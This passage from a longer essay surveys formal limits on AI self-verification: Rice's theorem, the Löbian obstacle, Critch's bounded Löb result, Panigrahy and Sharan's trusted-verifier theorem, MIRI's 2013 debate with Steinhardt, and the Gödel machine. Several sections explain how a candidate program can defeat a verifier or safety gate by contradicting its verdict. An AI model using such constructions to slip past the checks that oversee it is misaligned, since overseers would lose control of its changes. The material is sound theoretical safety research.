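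P resembles the defiant candidate because it would do the opposite of what a proof about it established. The program that looks for a proof of its own halting does what the proof established, so no contradiction arises. Löb's sentence L is cooperative in the same way. The argument that uses L ends by proving φ in T, whereas the proof of Rice's theorem shows that no perfect verifier exists.

If T is sound, the undecidability of halting implies that T is incomplete. Otherwise, we could solve the halting problem by searching for a proof in T that a given program halts or that it doesn't. This argument shows that T cannot settle some question about halting, but it doesn't identify the question, and Oberhoff points out that Gödel's second theorem does not follow naturally from it. To show that T cannot prove its own consistency, Oberhoff uses P again. T can prove that if T is consistent, P never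 halts. If T could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove that P never halts, which a consistent T cannot do. This step depends on T's ability to reason about its own proofs, which Rice's theorem does not require.

### One copy whose code is fully known

If the only successor a parent will ever consider is an exact copy of itself, a program that always prints "approve" gives the right verdict if the copy is good. Löb's theorem still prevents T from proving that every program the copy approves will be good.

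This can also happen when the class of successors is infinite. For example, infinitely many programs differ from the parent only in their comments, the notes for human readers that a computer ignores. An algorithm can recognise each one by deleting the comments and comparing what is left with the parent's code. These programs all behave alike, so if the parent is good, a verifier that approves all of them never makes a mistake. The parent has this algorithm but cannot prove in T that it is correct.

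T is consistent exactly when a program that searches T for a contradiction never halts. This equivalence doesn't bring in the undecidability of the halting problem, because whether a single program halts has a fixed answer, which a stronger theory may be able to prove.

### A parent that has the missing axioms

In the reverse case, the parent uses a stronger theory than its successor. The parent reasons in T⁺, which is T together with the soundness schema for T. In the new axioms, □ refers only to proofs in T. The successor accepts pairs of numbers from other programs if the pairs come with valid proofs in T.

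The parent can now approve this successor under the lenient specification. It needs only one of the new axioms, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which implies that T is consistent. That was the only fact missing from a proof that this successor never sets a wrong pair, as in the example of the pair 3 and 5.

Other specifications require more than the consistency of T. Suppose the successor approves any program that T proves will earn the $20. No finite calculation can show that a program will never earn the money, so T could be consistent and still prove falsely that a program will earn it. The soundness schema has a separate statement for each program, but the parent needs a single sentence that covers all of them: "for every program *n*, if T proves that *n* will earn the $20, then *n* will earn it". Logicians call axioms of this form *uniform reflection*. The designers can add them too,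 if they trust T.

None of these axioms lets the parent judge arbitrary code. Rice's theorem applies to every algorithmic verifier, including one that reasons in T⁺. If T⁺ is consistent, a proof gate for T⁺ still rejects some good successors, such as one that sets the registers to 3 and 5 only after finding a contradiction in T⁺.

The Löbian obstacle is absent only because the successor uses a weaker theory than the parent does, and it returns if the successor is a copy of the parent.

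### A limit on the length of proofs

Both limits disappear in principle if the successor may use only proofs in T of at most *k* characters and ignores any submission longer than that. Only finitely many submissions are then possible, so an algorithm can try each of them on the successor and see whether it ever accepts a wrong pair.

T can also prove "if □ₖφ, then φ" for any particular φ and *k*, even if φ is false. Checking every string of up to *k* characters settles whether any of them is a proof of φ. If one is, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If none is, the check can be written out as a proof in T that □ₖφ is false, and the conditional again follows. This argument does not assume that T is consistent.

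The difficulty is the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, and 50 characters are too few for most useful proofs. Sometimes there is a shorter proof than one that checks every string. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák showed that, for a broad range of theories T, the length of a proof that T has no contradiction of at most *k* characters can be polynomial in *k* instead of exponential, but must keep growing as *k* grows.

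A single argument that covers every limit would be more useful to a parent, such as a proof of "for every *k*, if □ₖ(3 × 5 = 12), then 3 × 5 = 12". Every proof has finite length, so this sentence is equivalent to the consistency of T. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the sentence, although it can prove the case for each *k* separately.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a more general result, in which the statement may itself depend on *k*. Let *p*(*k*) be a formula about the number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose that T proves:

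for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*).

Then there is a number *k̂* such that T proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above *k̂*.

How fast *f* must grow depends on how long a proof T needs to show that another proof exists. If φ has a proof of *n* characters, let *E*(*n*) be a bound on the number of characters T needs to prove that fact. For any constant *c*, *f*(*k*) must eventually exceed every multiple of *E*(*c* log *k*). Critch expects *E*(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in practical proof systems, in which case *f* only has to grow faster than log *k*.

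The proof follows Löb's, with a character limit for each step. It replaces L with a sentence that depends on *k*: "if T proves this sentence in at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)". The limit *g*(*k*) grows faster than log *k* but more slowly than *f*(*k*), with enough of a gap to fit the intermediate steps. As in Löb's proof, T eventually proves the sentence, here for all large *k* at once. That general proof has some fixed length N. Applying it to one value of *k* mainly requires writing out the digits of *k*, so the resulting proof has about 2N + log *k* characters plus a constant. For large *k* this is less than *g*(*k*), so the condition in the sentence is satisfied and *p*(*k*) follows.

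A general proof would give the parent a short proof of every capped trust statement, about log *k* characters plus a constant. Critch's theorem limits this gain, because T has a general proof only if it can prove *p*(*k*) outright for all large *k*. Otherwise the parent needs a separate proof for each limit *k*.

Critch's main application involves programs whose behaviour anyone could determine by running them long enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof, up to a length limit *k*, that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

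FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself if *k* is large enough. This is hard to predict because each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch put the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them initially predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. To prove the result, let *p*(*k*) be the statement "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". T can prove from the code that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof within the limit, then *p*(*k*) is true. The bounded theorem then gives *p*(*k*) for all large *k*.

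Critch proves that two programs with different code also cooperate, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and its limit on proof length rises enough with the length of the opponent's code. Löb's reasoning determines the outcome in all these games, even though every program halts.

### A halting oracle

An *oracle* for the halting problem is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts on a given input. Suppose T is sound and the parent has such an oracle. The parent can then form a new theory, T*, by adding to T every true statement of the form "this program never halts on this input" as an axiom. A program with the oracle can recognise the axioms of T*, although no algorithm can.

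T* proves "if □φ, then φ" for every φ, where □ still refers to proofs in T. There are two possibilities:

- T proves φ. Then T* proves φ as well, and the conditional follows.
- T does not prove φ. Then Search(φ) never halts. This is a true "never halts" statement, so it is an axiom of T*. It implies that □φ is false, and the conditional follows.

The consistency of T is also a "never halts" statement, so T* has it as an axiom. The parent can therefore approve a successor that acts on proofs in T, at least under the lenient specification. (Uniform reflection for the $20 specification is still out of reach, because T* proves its cases one by one and not as a single sentence.)

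The oracle also lets the parent judge any ordinary successor that takes no input. To check the lenient specification, the parent asks the oracle whether a program that runs the successor and stops at the first wrong pair ever halts. To check the stricter one, it asks the same about a program that stops when the successor sets the registers to 2 and 6. Some semantic properties remain undecidable even with the oracle, such as whether a program halts on all inputs.

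Both limits return if the successor has the oracle too. The oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, which don't consult an oracle. If a program with the oracle could decide halting for all programs with the oracle, a second such program could use the first to check whether the second halts, and then do the opposite, as in the original proof. Löb's proof also works for T*, because all three facts about □ still hold if □ means "T* proves" and T describes the axioms of T* in the natural way. A parent that reasons in T* therefore cannot prove that T* is consistent, and it cannot approve a copy of itself.

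A theory with noncomputable axioms can prove its own consistency. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, mentions an example by Karl-Georg Niebergall. It uses two extensions of Peano arithmetic, one with uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic and the other with all true "never halts" statements, and keeps only the theorems they share. Each extension can prove that the other is consistent, which implies that the common part is consistent, so the consistency of the common part is one of its own theorems. At least one of the three facts behind Löb's theorem must therefore fail for the common part. This does not help an ordinary parent, which has no way to recognise the axioms.

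### Theories that prove their own consistency

Some theories with mechanically recognisable axioms also prove their own consistency, but they have to be very weak. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is roughly Peano arithmetic without induction. Pudlák proved that no consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms that contains Q can prove its own consistency, as logicians usually formulate it. Dan Willard found weaker theories that can. They prove many facts about particular numbers, but not that adding 1 to a number always gives another number.

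Willard built some of the axioms with the same self-referential technique that produces L. Pakhomov constructs a more natural example, a set theory that proves the existence of each finite set individually. Any finite selection of its axioms is true in some finite collection of sets. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so the contradiction would have to be true in one of these collections, which is impossible. Pakhomov shows that the theory can carry out a version of this argument about itself, even though it cannot prove that arbitrarily large numbers exist.

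This weakness can interfere with Löb's proof. The second fact about □ requires that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ combine into a longer proof of ψ, which has a larger number as its code. A theory that cannot prove that there is always a larger number may be unable to prove that this longer proof exists.

The escape is also fragile. Some of Willard's theories prove their own consistency with respect to *semantic tableaux*, a proof method that can need much longer proofs than the usual one. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, reports that two such results no longer hold if the theory also assumes that any two numbers have a product.

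Rice's theorem does not depend on this choice of theory. Even for theories this weak, it can be undecidable which formulas they prove. An appendix to Pakhomov's paper shows that his set theory and R, an arithmetic even weaker than Q, can interpret each other, meaning that each can prove translations of the other's axioms. No algorithm can determine what R proves, and the same is true of any theory that can interpret R. So although Pakhomov's theory can prove its own consistency, no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem of that theory.

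Proving consistency is also weaker than proving the soundness schema. Suppose that T can prove □φ whenever it proves φ, and that it has a Gödel sentence G, equivalent in T to "T does not prove G". (R is already strong enough for both.) Suppose T also proved "if □G, then G". Then T could prove that if □G is true, G is true, and so □G is false. It follows in T that □G is false, which is equivalent to G. Since T has now proved G, it can also prove □G, which is a contradiction. This argument uses only the first of the three facts about □, so a consistent theory still cannot prove its own soundness schema when the other two fail.

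A parent that used such a theory could not even prove that a program that adds 1 to its input always returns an answer.

### A verifier that people trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) draw on both limits to prove that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

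The defiant candidate illustrates the proof if the verifier always halts and the candidate treats "unsure" like "reject". A reliable verifier cannot approve this candidate, so the candidate sets the registers to 2 and 6 and earns the $20. Anyone who assumes the verifier is reliable can prove this in a few lines, but the verifier can never give the correct verdict.

Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is about halting, and it also covers verifiers that may run forever. Instead of running the verifier, their program receives a purported record of the verifier's run as part of its input. It checks every step of the record and acts on the recorded verdict. The check always ends because the record is finite.

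The same self-reference used in the proof of Rice's theorem prevents the verifier from approving the candidate. The human advantage has a different explanation, closer to Löb's theorem. Suppose the verifier searches for proofs in T up to some length limit. If T had a short proof that this verifier is reliable, a few more lines would turn it into a short proof that the candidate is good. The verifier would find that proof, approve the candidate and be wrong. If a verifier of this kind is reliable, T therefore has no short proof of its reliability. The humans have a short proof only because they assume the verifier's reliability as an extra axiom.

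A second machine with the same axiom could prove as much as the humans can. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore distinguish their theorem from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's results show that human minds are superior to machines. The axiom can also be false. If people trust an unreliable verifier, it may approve the candidate, and their proof that the candidate sets 2 and 6 then has a false conclusion.

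Panigrahy and Sharan also prove that this gap does not depend on undecidability. They consider whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps, N, which anyone can settle by running it that long. They build a program that halts only if the verifier concludes that it will not halt within N steps. If the verifier is accurate and runs for fewer than about N steps, it must answer "don't know". Someone who trusts the verifier has a short proof, whose length does not grow with N, that the program does not halt within N steps. As with Critch's capped proofs, the question is decidable, but answering it quickly requires an assumption about the verifier.

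Panigrahy and Sharan note that training a new version of the verifier to recognise the old candidate doesn't solve the problem, because a new candidate can call the new version. The parent with T⁺ has a similar problem with successors that use T⁺.

### A successor that contains its parent's checker

A proof gate that replaces its parent will usually contain the parent's proof checker, and an exact copy always does. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a candidate program that defeats the verifier by running the verifier on the candidate's own text and then doing the opposite of what the verdict implies. A successor that uses the checker only on pairs of numbers, or on other programs, does neither, even though it contains the checker.

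Suppose the designers let the parent approve any exact copy of itself, including this new rule, in addition to any program with a proof in T. If T is consistent, the rule does no harm under the lenient specification, even though T cannot prove that the copy deserves approval. The copy approves only programs with proofs in T and further copies, and none of these ever sets a wrong pair. A similar exception for the defiant candidate would do harm, because the candidate would respond to approval by setting 3 and 5, a wrong pair.

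A program that runs the verifier on its own text can still be verifiable. For example, a successor might run the verifier on itself, set the registers to 2 and 6 if the verdict is "approve", and otherwise do nothing. It meets the lenient specification whatever the verdict, and a parent can prove this from a few lines of code.

Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that AI systems with general-purpose abilities might plausibly call a verifier. A coding agent that runs its work through an automated gate before submitting it already does this. But the agent normally does so in order to pass, so their theorem does not show that the gate must fail on the agent's work. The theorem would apply if the agent chose its behaviour after approval to contradict the verdict.

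### Is a self-model what is missing?

Zhang and colleagues list both Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle among the formal obstacles to recursive self-improvement, and attribute both to the lack of a "faithful functional self-model". They argue that a system cannot trust its future reasoning, or decide whether a modification is an improvement, without an explicit internal representation of how it processes inputs, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself.

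The Löbian obstacle remains even when the successor is an exact copy of the parent. The parent already has the copy's complete code, and a more faithful model would not supply the missing proof that T is consistent.

The diagnosis does not fit Rice's theorem either, because the theorem already assumes that the verifier receives the complete text of every program it judges, and no representation could be more faithful. Zhang and colleagues define self-improving programs that can always recover their own source code exactly and simulate it for a limited number of steps. Even so, they use Rice's theorem in their appendix to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a modified program meets a performance target.

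Their diagnosis may be right about a third problem they list, that current systems soon stop improving when they revise their own work. A system that cannot predict where it will make mistakes may well choose poor modifications, and a better self-model could help. But this is an empirical claim about current systems, and neither theorem supports it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy does not depend on the diagnosis. They evaluate each modification only over a bounded number of simulated steps, which makes the evaluation decidable, and they require only "approximate successor trust" over the same period. Within that period, this validly avoids both limits, for the same reason that T can check all proofs of at most *k* characters. It gives no assurance about a successor's later behaviour, and they do not define approximate trust precisely enough to show how errors would accumulate over many successors.

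### The two limits side by side

| | Rice's theorem | The Löbian obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| What it quantifies over | All programs that one verifier might have to judge | All statements that one successor might prove and act on |
| What is missing | An algorithm that always halts with the right verdict | An axiom that lets the parent infer φ from □φ, or at least the consistency of T |
| What removes it | Accepting that some good programs will fail to get approval, or restricting the programs to a class that an algorithm can judge | Giving the parent a stronger theory than its successor, or having the successor test its results directly |
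| What a limit on length does | A limit on running time makes behaviour within that time decidable | A limit on proof length makes each trust statement provable, but T may have no single proof for all limits |
| What a halting oracle does | Settles whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether programs with the same oracle do | Supplies the missing axioms for T, but not for the larger theory T* |
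| What does not help | Adding axioms to the verifier's theory | Knowing the successor's code completely |

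## Does ordinary program analysis already answer the Löbian obstacle?

Engineers prove facts about programs every day, although Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs. In late 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued that the Löbian obstacle would be just as harmless in practice. He was replying to a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI about theoretical progress that came later than it could have, which included some of MIRI's own results as examples. Steinhardt said MIRI had not thought about the Löbian obstacle concretely enough. He argued that people predict their own behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and that *program analysis*, the field that develops programs to check other programs, gets results despite undecidability. If MIRI expected such tools to fail for a human-level AI, he said, it should explain why.

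Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano were among those who answered. Christiano had developed the probabilistic logic that Muehlhauser's post used as an example. Fallenstein thought Steinhardt had refuted an argument from Rice's theorem that MIRI had never made.

### How an analyser copes with undecidability

A program analyser, as Steinhardt described it, takes a program and a specification and returns a proof that the program meets the specification, a counterexample showing that it does not, or "unsure". Such an analyser is reliable even though it does not settle every case, and an agent that gets "unsure" about one change to its code can try a different change.

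Analysers often work by *over-approximation*, covering every run the program could have and some it could not. If none of these runs breaks the specification, the program doesn't either. If one does, it may be an impossible run, so the analyser reports "unsure".

Steinhardt's example was a program in the language C that stores a description of the world and a number for how good that world is, its utility. The program repeats three steps: choose an action, update the world, and calculate the utility. The parent wants to replace the routine that chooses actions. Steinhardt's specification was that, from some step onwards, the new routine always gives higher utility than the old one would have:

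there is a number N such that *u*₂(*n*) > *u*₁(*n*) for every *n* > N,

where *u*₁(*n*) and *u*₂(*n*) are the utilities after *n* steps with the old and new routines.

Steinhardt suspected that this is undecidable for arbitrary routines, and Fallenstein confirmed it with a relative of the defiant candidate. This routine checks whether it meets the specification itself. If the answer is yes, it acts like the old routine, and if the answer is no, it acts like some better one. But the parent chooses the new routine, so it can choose one that is easy to analyse. Steinhardt proposed the following method:

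1. Divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces.
2. Draw an arrow from one piece to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second.
3. Follow the arrows to see which pieces the program might reach.

The pieces and arrows form a *finite automaton*, and the third step always ends because there are only finitely many pieces.

The successor that tests each pair for 8 and 12 shows how this works. It has infinitely many possible states, because the pair it is considering could be any two numbers, but four pieces are enough:

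- **Searching:** the registers are at 0 and the current pair is untested.
- **Passed:** the registers are at 0 and the current pair has sum 8 and product 12.
- **Right:** the registers hold 2 and 6.
- **Wrong:** the registers hold any other pair that the successor has set.

Arrows lead from "searching" to itself and to "passed", from "passed" to "right", and from "right" to itself. None leads to "wrong", so the successor meets the lenient specification.

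The analyser can't confirm the stricter specification with these pieces, because the arrow from "searching" to itself allows a run that searches forever, even though the real program has no such run. A poor choice of pieces can also prevent the analyser from reaching the first result. If we merge "searching" and "passed" into one piece, "registers at 0", that piece includes states in which the program is about to set 3 and 5. The program never reaches those states, but the analyser still has to draw an arrow from the merged piece to "wrong".

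An analyser can compare utilities by recording the lowest and highest utility in each piece. If the new routine always ends in pieces where the utility is at least 10, and the old one in pieces where it is at most 5, the new routine meets Steinhardt's specification.

Steinhardt granted that this is a fairly weak way to prove things, but pointed to its success with complex systems. Another commenter, who worked on the semantics of programming languages, objected to the claim that undecidability rarely comes up in practice. Researchers in that field run into Rice's theorem constantly, and they work around it by designing languages and methods that exclude the undecidable cases. The correction is fair, but it also confirms that the theorem can be worked around.

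### Checking behaviour and trusting reasoning

Steinhardt also suggested a more general method, in which the AI accepts any change that comes with a proof of safety. Some safe changes have no such proof, but Steinhardt did not consider that a serious loss. This is a proof gate, and Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from exactly this design. MIRI was not complaining that the gate would miss some safe programs, and its work on the obstacle was not an attempt to get round undecidability. (Fallenstein admitted having briefly hoped for progress in that direction at a workshop in April 2013, until Christiano explained why the hope was unfounded.)

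The difficulty appears when we ask why a proof gate is safe. The natural answer is that it accepts only changes with a proof of safety, and that what it has proved is true. Fallenstein did not object to this argument, but pointed out that Steinhardt did not let the AI use it. Steinhardt had called it naive for an AI to trust a modified version of itself on the grounds that this version would do only what it had proved safe. Steinhardt thought the proof had to address the details of the new program.

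Fallenstein answered by describing a long series of AIs, each building the next. The 999,999th AI builds the millionth on principles that neither the human designers nor the first AI could understand. Neither the designers nor the first AI can examine the millionth AI's code in advance, so they need a general argument that each AI in the series builds only safe AIs because a safe AI built it. The designers need this argument before they start the first AI, and the first AI needs it before it builds the second.

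Fallenstein distinguished two ways to justify a successor. One is to check its behaviour, for example by noting that a loop's counter falls by one each round and the loop stops when it reaches zero. The other is to trust its reasoning, by arguing that the successor will reason correctly about whatever it builds.

The method with pieces and arrows shows where the first way fails. One example is the successor that accepts pairs from other programs if they come with valid proofs in T. Its pieces could be "waiting", "proof accepted", "right" and "wrong". The analyser may leave out the arrow from "proof accepted" to "wrong" only if no wrong pair has a valid proof, that is, only if T is consistent. If the analyser has to justify in T each arrow it leaves out, it must draw this one and answer "unsure". Smaller pieces would not help, because T cannot prove that this successor meets the specification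 unless T is inconsistent.

Christiano made a similar point about programs that search for proofs. Simple Gödel-style arguments show that the claims a parent would want to prove about them are unprovable, and most interesting kinds of reasoning are harder to prove things about than plain proof search. Christiano would have accepted any justified belief about such programs, even without a proof. But in 2013 nobody had a formal account of an agent that can think "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

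### What an analyser doesn't claim about itself

The commenter JGWeissman argued that avoiding the halting problem does not avoid Löb's theorem, and illustrated this with a verifier for programs on Microsoft's .NET platform. These programs keep intermediate values on a stack, and an instruction that operates on numbers must not be given text from it. JGWeissman's verifier goes through the instructions and records which types of value could be on the stack at each point. Another commenter, V_V, noted that no algorithm can detect every such type error in arbitrary programs. JGWeissman replied that the verifier recognises only programs that one particular proof method can handle.

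A person had devised that method, and the verifier only filled in the details for each program. According to JGWeissman, analysers avoid Löb's theorem because they are not general reasoners and do not assert their own soundness. A powerful AI would have to devise methods of proof itself, and it would have to rely on those methods being sound to approve its own future decisions.

Steinhardt had observed that one can run an analyser on its own code and nothing special happens. That is true if the question is whether the analyser ever makes a type error, which concerns its own behaviour. Whether its verdicts on other programs are correct is a different question, but T can settle that too for the stack verifier. T can prove, by induction on the number of steps, that a program the verifier accepts never makes a type error.

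A parent that reasons in T can therefore approve a successor that will use this verifier on programs nobody has written yet. Ordinary mathematics justifies this trust in the successor's reasoning because the verifier's rules are much weaker than T. JGWeissman was right that the narrowness of analysers matters, but the reason is that it leaves them weaker than the parent. The obstacle returns when the successor can use all the reasoning that the parent can.

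Steinhardt also suggested that Gödel's theorem is the greater obstacle, since self-trust would be no problem for a complete theory, and that a method for overcoming it should therefore overcome Löb's theorem too. JGWeissman replied that analysers cope with Gödel's theorem by answering "unsure" rather than overcoming it, and that this does not help an agent that needs to trust its own proofs. Steinhardt's suggestion could not help a parent anyway, because no consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic is complete.

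### From bubble sort to a new safety module

V_V, who doubted that MIRI had found anything important, proposed a test case. An AI controls a robot arm in a box that contains cooking tools, ingredients for a cake and a red button that kills a puppy. A planner proposes actions, and a safety module vetoes any action with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The module also vetoes actions whose results it can't predict, such as throwing a tool that might bounce off a wall. V_V stipulated that the module has no bugs.

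The cakes are not very good, so the designers let the planner rewrite the AI's code, including the module, provided the module approves each rewrite. Fallenstein expected this AI to be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because its designers had not built the module with self-modification in mind. V_V then asked whether the module would really stop the planner from replacing bubble sort with merge sort.

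Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. For 1,000 numbers, bubble sort can need about 500,000 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. Both routines return the numbers in ascending order, and a list of numbers has only one such arrangement, so T can prove that the routines agree on every list. The rest of the code stays the same, so apart from its speed the new AI will behave as the old one would have. The proof need not involve the button or anyone's reasoning.

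Whether this proof is enough depends on the module's rule for approving rewrites. If the rule is that the new AI must do nothing the old one would not have done, the module can approve merge sort, as V_V expected. But if the rule is that the new AI must never press the button, the module also has to prove that the old AI would never have pressed it. That includes proving that the module's own future verdicts will be correct. If the module bases those verdicts on proofs in T, the Löbian obstacle prevents it from approving even merge sort.

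Under the second rule, the AI could not justify leaving its code alone either. Christiano elsewhere gave the example of an agent offered $10 to kill itself. If the agent has no grounds to think its later decisions will be good, it has no reason to refuse. In his later Arbital essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano also asks why an agent without this kind of trust should value its own continued existence.

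The comparative rule is therefore better for sorting, but it needs adjusting as the changes become larger. Suppose the planner has one minute for each decision. With merge sort it can consider more plans in that minute, so it may choose a plan that the old AI would never have reached. Every plan still goes through the same module, and T can prove this from the code. The rule can then limit the new AI to what the old module would have approved.

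The planner might next propose a module that calculates how a thrown spoon will bounce. This module approves some plans that the old one vetoed, so the old verdicts are no longer enough to judge it by. But given a description of how spoons move, T may be able to prove that the calculation is accurate to within a centimetre, and that any plan the new module approves keeps the spoon more than a centimetre from the button. The parent is still checking behaviour, as it did with the test for 8 and 12.

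Now suppose the new module approves any plan for which it finds a proof in T that the plan will not press the button. The old verdicts do not cover these plans, and the parent no longer has a single calculation to check. It needs the soundness schema for every plan the module might approve, so it faces the Löbian obstacle.

Even a tiny change to the code can have this effect. Suppose the old module already relied on proofs in T but searched for only an hour, and a proposed rewrite would extend the search to a day. The rewrite changes a single number, but it allows approvals that the old module would not have given. Without trust in T, the parent could justify them only by checking every proof that a day's search might find.

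The designers can relax the comparative rule once more and allow any plan that has a proof in T, since they trust T themselves. In a related discussion, a commenter asked whether it would be enough for a parent to prove that its successor is reliable if the parent is. One reply warned that an agent that assumes its own consistency as an axiom becomes inconsistent. Another suggested that the agent could act on a proof of "if I am consistent, then this is good", which avoids this problem, but noted that its successors would still never gain proof strength. A comparative rule also passes on any mistake in the original module.

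### Human reasoning and simulation

Fallenstein agreed with Steinhardt that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the Löbian obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough for an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. Fallenstein told MIRI that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of getting through a billion rewrites. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a simulated copy of Steinhardt's brain trying to make billions of small improvements to itself, and expected the copy to lose its original values, stop working, or conclude that it needed formal proofs for most of the changes. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, added that a mistaken change to how an agent makes decisions affects everything it does afterwards, whereas a person's wrong prediction usually affects one situation.

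Steinhardt's preferred tool was a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value always equals its current one. Fallenstein worked out how a related idea could apply. Each AI in the series gets a quality score from 0 to 1, where 0 means a catastrophe from which the series never recovers. Because no score is above 1, the expected score cannot exceed the probability that the score is above 0. So if the expected score never falls from one AI to the next, a series that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99 per cent chance of never reaching 0, even if some rewrites carry a much larger risk than one in 100 billion.

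Fallenstein considered this mostly a restatement of the problem, because it does not explain how to keep the expected score from falling. Steinhardt thought the restatement was valuable because it suggests a policy of taking a risk only if the AI expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. The calculation shows that tiny risks at every step are not strictly necessary. But the parent still needs a reason to believe that its successor's expected score is at least as high as its own, and Steinhardt did not say what that reason would be.

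Another commenter suggested that a parent could run its successors in simulation instead of proving anything about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed a similar proposal with Steinhardt in October 2013, in a conversation that Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky would trust a thousand random draws from a barrel as a guide to the next draw, but he argued that a first attempt in the real world is not a draw from the same barrel as 10,000 successes in simulation. He added that superintelligence would change conditions that nobody had been able to vary before. Steinhardt replied that an AI which adopted policies just because they had worked before, without analyzing their robustness, would not function well in the first place.

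Yudkowsky's objection is strong when a successor will face situations unlike any of its tests, but it is weaker for the registers. Suppose the successor that accepts proofs in T has received a million submissions in simulation, many of them attempts to deceive it, and has never accepted a wrong pair. That is some evidence that T is consistent, and mathematicians' confidence in ZFC rests partly on similar experience. A parent allowed to act on such evidence does not need the proof that Löb's theorem rules out.

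### The missing example and what each side conceded

Steinhardt's main complaint was that MIRI had no concrete example of the obstacle. The argument from Löb's theorem was abstract, and every case Steinhardt knew from work on AI and verification was evidence against it. Fallenstein could describe simple agents that reason in logic about a completely specified world and meet the obstacle, but not a realistic AI that meets it, because nobody knew how to write a realistic AI of that kind.

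MIRI still had no such example three years later, when the Open Philanthropy Project asked twelve experts to review some of its papers. One reviewer observed that a paper about making a theorem prover reason about its own proofs was motivated by self-updating programs but did not try out any. Soares (2016) agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly.

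Another reviewer proposed two easier solutions. The designers could add enough soundness axioms for any fixed number of generations, or they could let the AI improve some of its components as long as these kept certain weak properties. Soares agreed that the first proposal helps "in a sense", but thought it treats a symptom of not understanding how reasoning about oneself should work. MIRI had tried the second and found it did not help. This may be because, as with the robot in the box, the AI can easily replace its sorting routine or its planner while the module stays the same, but doing so does not tell it when to trust a new module.

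Both sides made concessions. Steinhardt accepted that an AI cannot justify a successor merely by pointing out that the successor will act on proofs. When Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt expected some safe form of reasoning to exist that is closer to human thought and not subject to Löb's theorem, Steinhardt said this was essentially right. Steinhardt had no such method to offer. In an earlier thread, Steinhardt had admitted having no strong reasons for confidence in these intuitions and had said it was reasonable for MIRI to pursue its own approach.

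On the other side, Fallenstein told MIRI that a realistic AI would use logic as one tool among several. Christiano wrote that nobody expected the world to be destroyed because an AI could not handle the Löbian obstacle. Researchers studied it because it was a precise problem that existing accounts of reasoning could not solve. Christiano added that replacing proofs with probabilities weakens the impossibility results but does not by itself provide a method that works.

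By 2016 Soares agreed with most of a reviewer's argument that the obstacle would probably not be a problem for an AI that judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares still thought the research worthwhile, because practical approximations of an unworkable method will probably not work well either. Soares saw the remaining disagreement as mainly about how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how much basic research could influence which kind of AI people build first.

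## What self-improving designs do about each limit

Ten years before Steinhardt and Fallenstein argued about proof gates, Jürgen Schmidhuber published a full design for a machine that may rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Some later designs keep this rule but restrict the successor, while others change the logic behind the proofs or no longer require proof.

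### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and need not be very good at it. The other searches for proofs in a theory T. Besides arithmetic and probability, T has axioms that describe the computer, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

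The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a program called *switchprog* and a proof. It looks for a proof of a *target theorem*, which has this form:

the utility of running switchprog at time *t* is higher than the utility of continuing to search.

When the searcher finds a suitable proof, a checking routine makes sure that time *t* has not passed, waits until *t*, and hands control to switchprog. The new program may overwrite almost everything, including the searcher.

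"Continuing to search" covers every rewrite the machine might otherwise find later, so switchprog must have higher utility than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber derives a "global optimality theorem" from this: if T is consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out meets that condition. Consistency is enough if a calculation could refute any false target theorem, as it could for a short life in a fully described environment. Otherwise T's theorems about utility must also be true, as with the $20 specification.

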